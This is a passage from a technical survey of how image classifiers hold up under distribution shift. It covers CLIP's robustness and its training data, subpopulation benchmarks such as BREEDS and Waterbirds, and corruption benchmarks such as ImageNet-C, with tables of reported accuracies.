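Accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't follow a single linear trend with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's images scored close to chance, while more accurate models gained at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. Later models quickly closed the gap between the two accuracies because the images had been hard for that ResNet-50 rather than for classifiers in general.

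### CLIP, and why it was more robust

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its caption would get similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without any further training ("zero-shot"). The user encodes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

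CLIP was well above the line on several natural shifts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that it lost about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. They considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. The earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet had already given evidence against the first explanation.

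To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images and this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.

They then tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They pretrained an encoder on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. CLIP-style training on the same captioned images was already known to give above-baseline robustness. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

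Changing the prompts affected robustness no more than mixing in random guesses did, and contrastive training on ImageNet gave little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that robustness came mainly from the kind of images in the training data.

The case against captions is strong because the comparison used identical images. The conclusion about training data is also convincing, but it doesn't identify which property of the data matters. Results for two CLIP models in a later comparison suggest that several properties may matter. OpenAI's version and one trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, had the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (63.4% and 62.9%). But OpenAI's version did better on ImageNet-A (31.4% against 21.6%), while the LAION version did better on ImageNet-Sketch (49.4% against 42.3%).

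### Are the shifted images already in the training data?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They searched LAION-400M for near-copies of the test images and found them for 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, or 3.1%. ImageNet's training set had near-copies of only 18 of the sketches. LAION-400M overlapped much less with the other shifted sets, with near-copies of 297 images in ImageNet-R, 24 in ImageNetV2, 5 in ImageNet-A and none in ObjectNet.

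They then removed the roughly 8.3 million training images that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet image did, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would have scored about 14%, so the removed images account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But this removed only the sketches most like the test images, so CLIP could still have learned from millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions. In a version of LAION with duplicates removed, at least 7.9% of the images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

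One CLIP model was trained on 57 million images that a classifier had marked as photographs, and another on 57 million random images from the same collection. Misplaced images were also removed from the test sets. The photograph-only model averaged 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the other model. Replacing 13 million of its photographs with renditions raised its average to 40.8%. The photograph-only model's relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

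The photograph-only model, trained without renditions, kept CLIP's effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. CLIP therefore probably does well on drawings largely because it was trained on drawings, and its success with new photographs probably has another source, perhaps the variety of photographs on the web. But no one removed photographs with odd viewpoints or cluttered backgrounds, so the training data may well contain the "shift" in ObjectNet too. Testing this would be harder, because it is unclear exactly which photographs to remove.

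The result also affects what effective robustness means for these models. The measure treats ImageNet as the source data, but zero-shot CLIP has no ImageNet training phase. For CLIP, ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch are both target data, and a small difference between its scores may only mean that its training prepared it about equally well for both. Singh and colleagues note that it is unclear which data sets are in or out of distribution for such a model. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* still uses ImageNet as its in-distribution reference.

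### Results for newer encoders

Accuracy on most of these test sets has risen sharply. The table compares results for two older models, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2023, with linear-probe results from *DINOv3* (2025) and zero-shot results from *Perception Encoder* (2025). Perception Encoder, a model from Meta, learns from captioned images, as CLIP does. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. All figures are percentages.

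| Model | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 77.2 | 65.6 | 36.6 | 39.8 | 27.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-B/32), zero-shot | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 31.4 |
| DINOv2, linear probe | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 |
| DINOv3, linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 |
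| Perception Encoder, zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 |

DINOv3, trained without captions, comes close to Perception Encoder, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that language is not essential. Encoders with similar ordinary accuracy can also differ much more under shift. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 10 on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ObjectNet.

The gap on ImageNetV2 has proved more stubborn. DINOv3's probe loses 7.0 points there, hardly better than the 7.5 that NoisyStudent lost in 2020.

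The two rows for Perception Encoder use the same encoder, so they suggest how fitting a linear head to one data set affects accuracy. The probe is 3.9 points better than the zero-shot classifier on ImageNet but only 1.4 points better on ImageNetV2, and it is 4.6 points worse on sketches. The head seems to pick up features that are useful for ImageNet photographs and misleading elsewhere. The differences on the other sets are less certain, since the two evaluations may have used different numbers of classes, which can change the score considerably. For example, Perception Encoder's zero-shot score on ObjectNet falls from 88.2% with the 113 shared classes to 79.0% with all 313.

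Fine-tuning the encoder can also reduce robustness. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report that fine-tuning CLIP improves accuracy on the downstream data but often lowers it under shift. CLIP's representations before and after fine-tuning scored 0.40 on a similarity index where 1 means the same geometry. Averaging the old and new weights, an established remedy, raised the score to 0.83. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found that versions of CLIP made robust to adversarial examples can be more vulnerable to naturally difficult inputs, in tests that included ImageNet-A.

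The best encoders score above 90% zero-shot on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so these sets now do little to separate them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) criticize ImageNet-era benchmarks generally for this, and add that high scores may reflect exposure to the test conditions during training.

Specialised images remain harder. The smaller CLIP model in the table, in a version trained on public data, scored 7.5% zero-shot on iWildCam and 13.0% on FMoW. This is surely partly because web captions seldom name the species in a blurred night photograph or the use of a building seen from a satellite. Labelled examples help, but the model with more pretraining data doesn't always do better with them. Singh and colleagues adapted encoders of equal size to iWildCam and Camelyon17. With only thousands of labelled images, DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3 pretrained on ImageNet alone, did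 better than CLIP on both familiar and new cameras and hospitals. CLIP was generally more robust when they used the full training sets.

Effective robustness is also harder to apply to these data. Earlier studies found a linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy on iWildCam, at least for some models, but the evidence for such a trend on Camelyon17 is mixed. Without a stable trend, a developer has no reliable baseline for a new hospital and needs labelled images from that hospital to learn how accurate the model is there.

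## What have benchmarks of subpopulation shift found?

Subpopulation benchmarks let researchers choose which groups differ, while natural benchmarks compare datasets that differ in many ways at once. Some subpopulation benchmarks, like BREEDS, keep certain subgroups out of the source data, and others change the proportions of groups the model has already seen. Ordinarily trained models do badly on both. Some training methods help when proportions change, though most of them need group labels for the examples. Researchers have made much less progress on unseen subgroups.

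### How BREEDS is built

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS from ImageNet without collecting or altering any images. ImageNet's classes are entries in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, from general to specific. The construction has four steps:

1. Repair the hierarchy. WordNet groups "umbrella" with "roof" because both are coverings, and its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch. The researchers regrouped the classes by appearance and put equally specific categories at the same level.
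2. Choose a level. The categories at that level become the superclasses, which the model has to predict.
3. Randomly pick the same number of ImageNet classes from each superclass, and drop any superclass that has too few.
4. Randomly assign half of these subclasses to the source and half to the target.

In the Living-17 task, for example, a model learns "ape" from gibbons and orangutans and then has to recognise gorillas and chimpanzees as apes. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so the way they were gathered doesn't change.

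A drop in accuracy would mean little if the target subclasses didn't visibly belong with the source ones. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers source images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new images into the two groups. The workers did only slightly worse on target subclasses than on source subclasses, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network beat the workers on source images but did worse than them on target images. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who have seen gorillas before will recognise them even when the superclass is unnamed, but the workers' results do show that the tasks make sense.

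### Accuracy on unseen subclasses

The table gives results for a ResNet-50, in percent. For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues froze the encoder and fitted a new last layer to labelled target images, which amounts to a linear probe.

| Task | Subclasses per superclass | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
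| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points, and retraining the last layer recovered between 58% and 81% of that drop. So the encoder had already learned much of what it needed to recognise a gorilla as an ape, but the original last layer used it poorly. The recovery percentages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the learning rate by test accuracy. Networks trained entirely on target data were still more accurate.

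The size of the drop also depended on which subclasses were missing. When Santurkar and colleagues chose target subclasses that were far from the source ones in the hierarchy, target accuracy fell further, but source accuracy stayed about the same. A developer could not have told from source accuracy alone which split was harder.

More accurate networks kept a larger share of their accuracy, while training methods designed for corruptions raised that share by a few percentage points at most. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports more promising results for classifiers that learn what images of each class look like and pick the best fit. These classifiers had effective robustness on Living-17 and considerably more on Entity-30. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) extends the BREEDS design to 25 categories, with 383 source subclasses and 3,872 unseen ones, to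 study whether a model's confidence still indicates its accuracy.

### Known groups in new proportions

In the other design, each group usually combines a label with an attribute that should not affect it. Waterbirds combines bird type with background. CelebA combines hair colour, which the model has to predict, with gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs show blond men. CivilComments, which has about 450,000 comments, pairs each of eight demographic identities with "toxic" or "not toxic" to form 16 groups. If a model does badly on comments that mention a particular religion but are not toxic, it may be treating the mention as a sign of toxicity.

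As the earlier example showed, changing the groups' proportions alters a model's average accuracy but not its worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy can also stay high when a model fails completely on a small group. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training set, so at those proportions a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Real models come close to this. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly but generalized poorly to new images from that group.

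Sagawa and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the model to reduce loss on the group where it is highest. At first this made no difference on CelebA, because the network already fitted every group almost perfectly, leaving little loss to reduce. It worked when they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy dropped by about one point. With the same penalty but ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, because the network could no longer fit every group and fitted the common ones rather than the rare ones.

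These failures come from large changes to the input, such as a forest in place of a lake, so a measure that tests only small changes may miss them.

### Which shifts the new methods help with

Yang and colleagues tested 20 training algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. They sorted the data sets by their main type of shift, using the four types described earlier: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalization. In the main experiments, the algorithms had no group labels at all.

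The algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute generalization, the type that includes BREEDS. For example, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced data, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On Living-17 it scored 26.3%, slightly below the 27.7% from ordinary training.

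To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training data separately for the encoder and the classifier on top of it. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Main type of shift | Balanced data for the encoder | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
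| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, an ordinarily trained encoder is usually good enough, and the errors come from the classifier. Retraining the last layer also helped in BREEDS, but there the researchers used labelled target images. Rebalancing a training set of gibbons and orangutans gives the classifier no new information about gorillas, which appear only in the target data.

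A method's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs in varied contexts, were negatively correlated across methods. DFR was the best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. They propose a statistic, K, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from a spurious correlation:

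K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, where this reweighting made the predictions worse. Bell and colleagues advise developers to trust the benchmark whose K is closest to the K of their own data. Developers need group labels for their data to make this comparison.

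The disagreement may be partly noise. In Yang and colleagues' experiments without group labels, DFR did slightly better than ordinary training on NICO++ (38.0% against 35.0%). Some other methods there scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images.

### When worst-group accuracy conflicts with other metrics

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on a test set with equal-sized groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found the same when it varied the proportions of groups in the training data. But worst-group accuracy was negatively correlated with worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and the worst case is the class with the lowest precision.

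A screening test shows how the conflict arises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the groups are the ill and the healthy (all figures are invented):

- Model A finds 30 of the ill patients and raises 19 false alarms. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and 30 of its 49 alarms are correct, a precision of 61%.
- Model B finds 45 of the ill patients and raises 95 false alarms. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but its precision is only 32%.

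Model B is better if a missed illness does much more harm than a false alarm. Worst-group accuracy isn't enough to choose between the models, because it doesn't account for how common the groups are.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Even methods that train without group labels often need them later to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *ProME* (2026), for instance, infers groups during training but uses true group labels in the validation data to select the model. *SAGE* (2026) reports that Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them, although its average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases.

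Yang and colleagues found a partial remedy that requires no group labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. On six data sets, they compared this and other stopping rules with an ideal rule that always picked the point of highest worst-group test accuracy. Worst-group accuracy fell 1.8 points short of the ideal with the worst-class rule, and 15.0 points short when training stopped at the highest average validation accuracy. The worst-class rule's shortfall was larger on CelebA, at 5.0 points. This makes sense, because accuracy on blond people as a whole is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men if most blond people in the data are women.

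Group labels are also of limited use if the validation data contain few examples of the rare groups. Waterbirds avoids this problem artificially, because its validation set splits each type of bird evenly between backgrounds, although its training set does not. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a harsher and perhaps more realistic case. For eight of their nine data sets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each rare group, so validation accuracy on a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

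In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from another. An ordinary network had 99.0% validation accuracy but 9.2% worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 53.9% when given the true group labels. They also tried to infer the groups by clustering maps of the image regions that the network relied on, but this failed to give usable labels for four of their nine data sets.

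With many groups, the worst group's score can be noisy even with a larger validation set. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that selecting models by their average score on the three worst groups usually gave better results.

### Do larger pretrained models help?

Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining data consistently improved worst-group accuracy, which raises the question of whether better pretraining could make these methods unnecessary. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-style models without further training. One test was UrbanCars, where a model has to tell city cars from country cars although the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may both suggest the wrong answer.

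Across models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, but only 0.05 for worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. For training set size, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

There is good evidence that making models larger doesn't help, but only weak evidence that it hurts. In matched comparisons, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average, but about as many improved as got worse. Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a gain of about 25 points, from 54.1% to 78.7%, to careful filtering of the training data. However, they compare averages over different sets of models, so some of the gain may come from differences in architecture.

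### When the worst group on the source is no guide to the target

Worst-group accuracy on the source data is a lower bound on accuracy on the target data only if the mix of examples within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most methods' worst-group accuracy fell notably. On CelebA, one method's excellent original score dropped by about 34.7% after a shift within the minority group.

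*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance shift, in which the relationship between the label and the source of the data changes. For example, a clinic might at first contribute only notes selected because they mention drug abuse, and later send all its notes. A model that has learned to associate the clinic's writing style with drug abuse will then flag too many notes as mentioning it.

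One study trained text classifiers on data from two sources. Half of the examples were positive overall, but about 80% were positive in one source and 20% in the other. The study then varied these rates in the test data, up to and beyond a full reversal. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original mix did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but the size of the shift predicted it well, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on three data sets.

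This seems to contradict the rule that worst-group accuracy stays the same under any proportions. The most likely explanation is that the contents of the groups changed, which would happen if each source counted as one group. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the notes that have their clinic's usual label and on 40% of the others. When 80% of each clinic's notes have the usual label, the model's accuracy at each clinic is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. If only 20% do, it falls to 51%. If the groups had been pairs of clinic and label, the worst-group accuracy would have been 40% from the start, and the developer would have had a warning.

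The five runs also used the same method, so their source scores may have been too similar to predict anything. The result shows that a good worst-group score on the source can mislead, but not that it usually does.

Simple remedies worked best. Discarding examples until source and label were uncorrelated gave an average worst-group accuracy of 65% after the reversal, compared with 57% for both ordinary training and group DRO. Tan and colleagues also recommend testing a model under a range of simulated shifts before deployment. These tests show how quickly accuracy declines, but to predict accuracy at a particular clinic, the developer still has to know how label rates there will change.

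## What have benchmarks of synthetic shift found?

Researchers create synthetic shifts themselves, so they know exactly what changed and can make the change weaker or stronger. ImageNet-C is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Models have become much better at it since 2019, but part of the gain came from training on images that resemble the test images.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

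Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every image. Researchers may train on other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions.

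Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ_s E(f, c, s) / Σ_s E(AlexNet, c, s).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

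For example, AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for brightness. A ResNet-50's rates are about 70.9% and 32.2%, so its corruption errors are 70.9 / 88.6 = 80% and 32.2 / 56.5 = 57%. If these were the only two corruptions, its mCE would be their mean, 68.5%. Over all 15 corruptions, it is 76.7%.

A model can have a low mCE because it is accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 104%, so the noise raised its error by slightly more percentage points than it raised AlexNet's. The average over all corruptions was 105%. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

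That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points, and AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet kept about 20% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept about 38%. Some later architectures improved by either measure. ResNeXt-50's error on clean images was only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE was 88.6%.

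Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing for ImageNet-C. The reference model can also differ. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN instead of AlexNet. On that benchmark, the small network MnasNet had 1.85 times the reference model's corruption error, despite a clean accuracy above 97%.

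### What synthetic shifts offer, and more realistic versions

If accuracy falls when a researcher adds fog to images, the fog is the cause, whereas a drop in accuracy from one hospital to another is much harder to explain. Synthetic shifts also take little work to produce, because the same code works on other images. Hendrycks and Dietterich released corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of a reduced ImageNet, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies their corruptions to ImageNetV2 and to three data sets in which a model must label every pixel.

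The new images can keep their original labels, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added. The labels become unreliable when the damage is severe enough to hide the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the object is often no longer visible.

The original corruptions treat a photograph as a flat surface, so their motion blur is the same for a nearby fridge and a distant wall. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, introduced 20 corruptions, most of which take account of the scene's geometry. For fog, they compute each pixel x of the new image as

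I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)),

where R is the original image, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance from the camera and β is the fog's thickness. If β is 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own light and one 30 metres away keeps 5%. For ordinary photographs, which don't record distance, another network estimates it. Methods that had improved robustness to earlier corruptions did much worse on these.

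*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths. Snow can then settle on an object instead of just covering the picture with white streaks. But the generator sometimes changes the object itself, so the label may be wrong. An automatic filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but also 12% of the good ones.

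### Why the strength of a shift matters

An average over severities can hide large differences between models. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise in ten steps, each raising the noise's standard deviation by 0.08 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They trained small networks on clean images and images with the first step of noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalization.

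The table shows percent accuracy for three of these methods. For each method, Li, Hong and colleagues took the three models that did best at step 4.

| Method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |

CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at step 4 but 5.4 points behind at step 5 and 10.6 points behind at step 6. Its lead at step 4 is within the variation between runs, so the ranking didn't clearly reverse. Still, two methods can perform about equally at one shift strength and very differently at the next. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking of models can change with the type and strength of the shift.

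Training on a strong shift doesn't always protect against a weaker one. Li, Hong and colleagues found that networks trained on clean and very noisy digits did well at the noise levels in between. But training on digits with the largest rotations could make a network worse at the smallest rotations. With photographs altered to look as if taken in the dark, training on the darkest images lowered accuracy even on clean photographs.

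They also fitted linear probes to CLIP on clean digits, where the probes were as accurate as a network trained from scratch. At the first step of noise, which leaves the digits easy to read, the probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder lost over 40 points more accuracy than the network trained from scratch. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse for small and moderate rotations and much better for large ones. Li, Hong and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is rare in CLIP's training data and rotation is more common. They didn't examine those data, but the contrast fits their explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer could not have predicted the failure on noisy digits from the probe's accuracy on clean ones.

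Severity is also a poor guide to how much different types of corruption harm a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images under 133 alterations. On a benchmark of mainly visual questions, mild glass blur lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points, while drastically reducing brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity. A severity level therefore has meaning only within one type of corruption, and it describes how the image looks to a person, not how hard it is for a model.

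### When training images resemble the test

Many methods for improving robustness rely on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Researchers who test such methods on ImageNet-C usually leave the 15 test corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that an augmentation can still resemble a test corruption closely enough to improve results on it. In one experiment, they trained networks on images made by superimposing altered copies of a photograph, and tested them on motion blur. Changing the copies' colours didn't help, but shifting the copies helped a lot, because overlapping shifted copies look like blur.

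To measure such resemblance, they describe a transformation t by its average effect on the features of a trained network:

φ(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖φ(a) − φ̄‖,

where φ̄ is the average of φ over random instances of the corruption. They use the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

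Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. This distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

This suggests that a method could do well on ImageNet-C and poorly on other corruptions. To test this, they made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C as a new set, ImageNet-C̄. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both sets. The table shows each method's error rates in percent and how many points it gained over ordinary training.

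| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, and AugMix, which mixes several kinds of alteration, had looked equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost most of its gain in robustness, while AugMix kept more than half. The new corruptions aren't simply harder, because five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline. Some of the robustness was real, but it was smaller than the ImageNet-C results suggested, by an amount that varied from method to method.

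Holding back a few corruptions for a final test makes sense only if they differ enough from the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one model to another, trains the first model on the original 15 types and tests the second on these four. Mintun and colleagues consider the four too similar to the others for this purpose. A model that has learned to handle the three kinds of noise in the original set will probably handle speckle noise too.

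### Have web-scale models outgrown ImageNet-C?

Models trained on web images have the same problem even without data augmentation, because the web contains many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues, who built LAION-C, easily found images in the LAION-400M dataset that resemble each of ImageNet-C's four groups of corruptions.

LAION-C instead uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it. Models also do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its images are unfamiliar, since a familiar kind of image can also be hard to recognise. When Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on the distortions,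 its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the images still contained enough information and the model had lacked the training to use it.

The best model tested averaged 67.5% on LAION-C's 16 broad classes, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. The best human observer scored 55.2%, after seeing each image for 2.5 seconds. So large models have some robustness to distortions that were probably absent from their training data. They may achieve it differently from people, for example by using small bits of background when stickers hide over 90% of the object.

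ImageNet-C can still separate strong encoders. *DINOv3* reports linear-probe scores on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, of 19.6 for DINOv3, 22.7 for Perception Encoder, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, another encoder trained on captioned images. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 differ much less on clean ImageNet photographs, where they are within 0.2 points of each other. Other web-trained models still score poorly on the benchmark. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for zero-shot CLIP, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

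ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore less novel to models than they once were, though they can still be difficult. A low score still reveals a weakness, but a high score is no longer good evidence that a model can handle a corruption it has never seen. CLIP's results with noise suggest that including a corruption somewhere in the training data doesn't guarantee robustness to it either.

Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure for a reusable encoder. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much common edits, such as JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, change an encoder's representation. They judged six encoders from OpenAI and Meta to be generally not robust across nine kinds of edit.

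### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

ImageNet-C measures how a model does on average over a list of corruptions that is the same for every model. In the notation of Hendrycks and Dietterich, corruption robustness is

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

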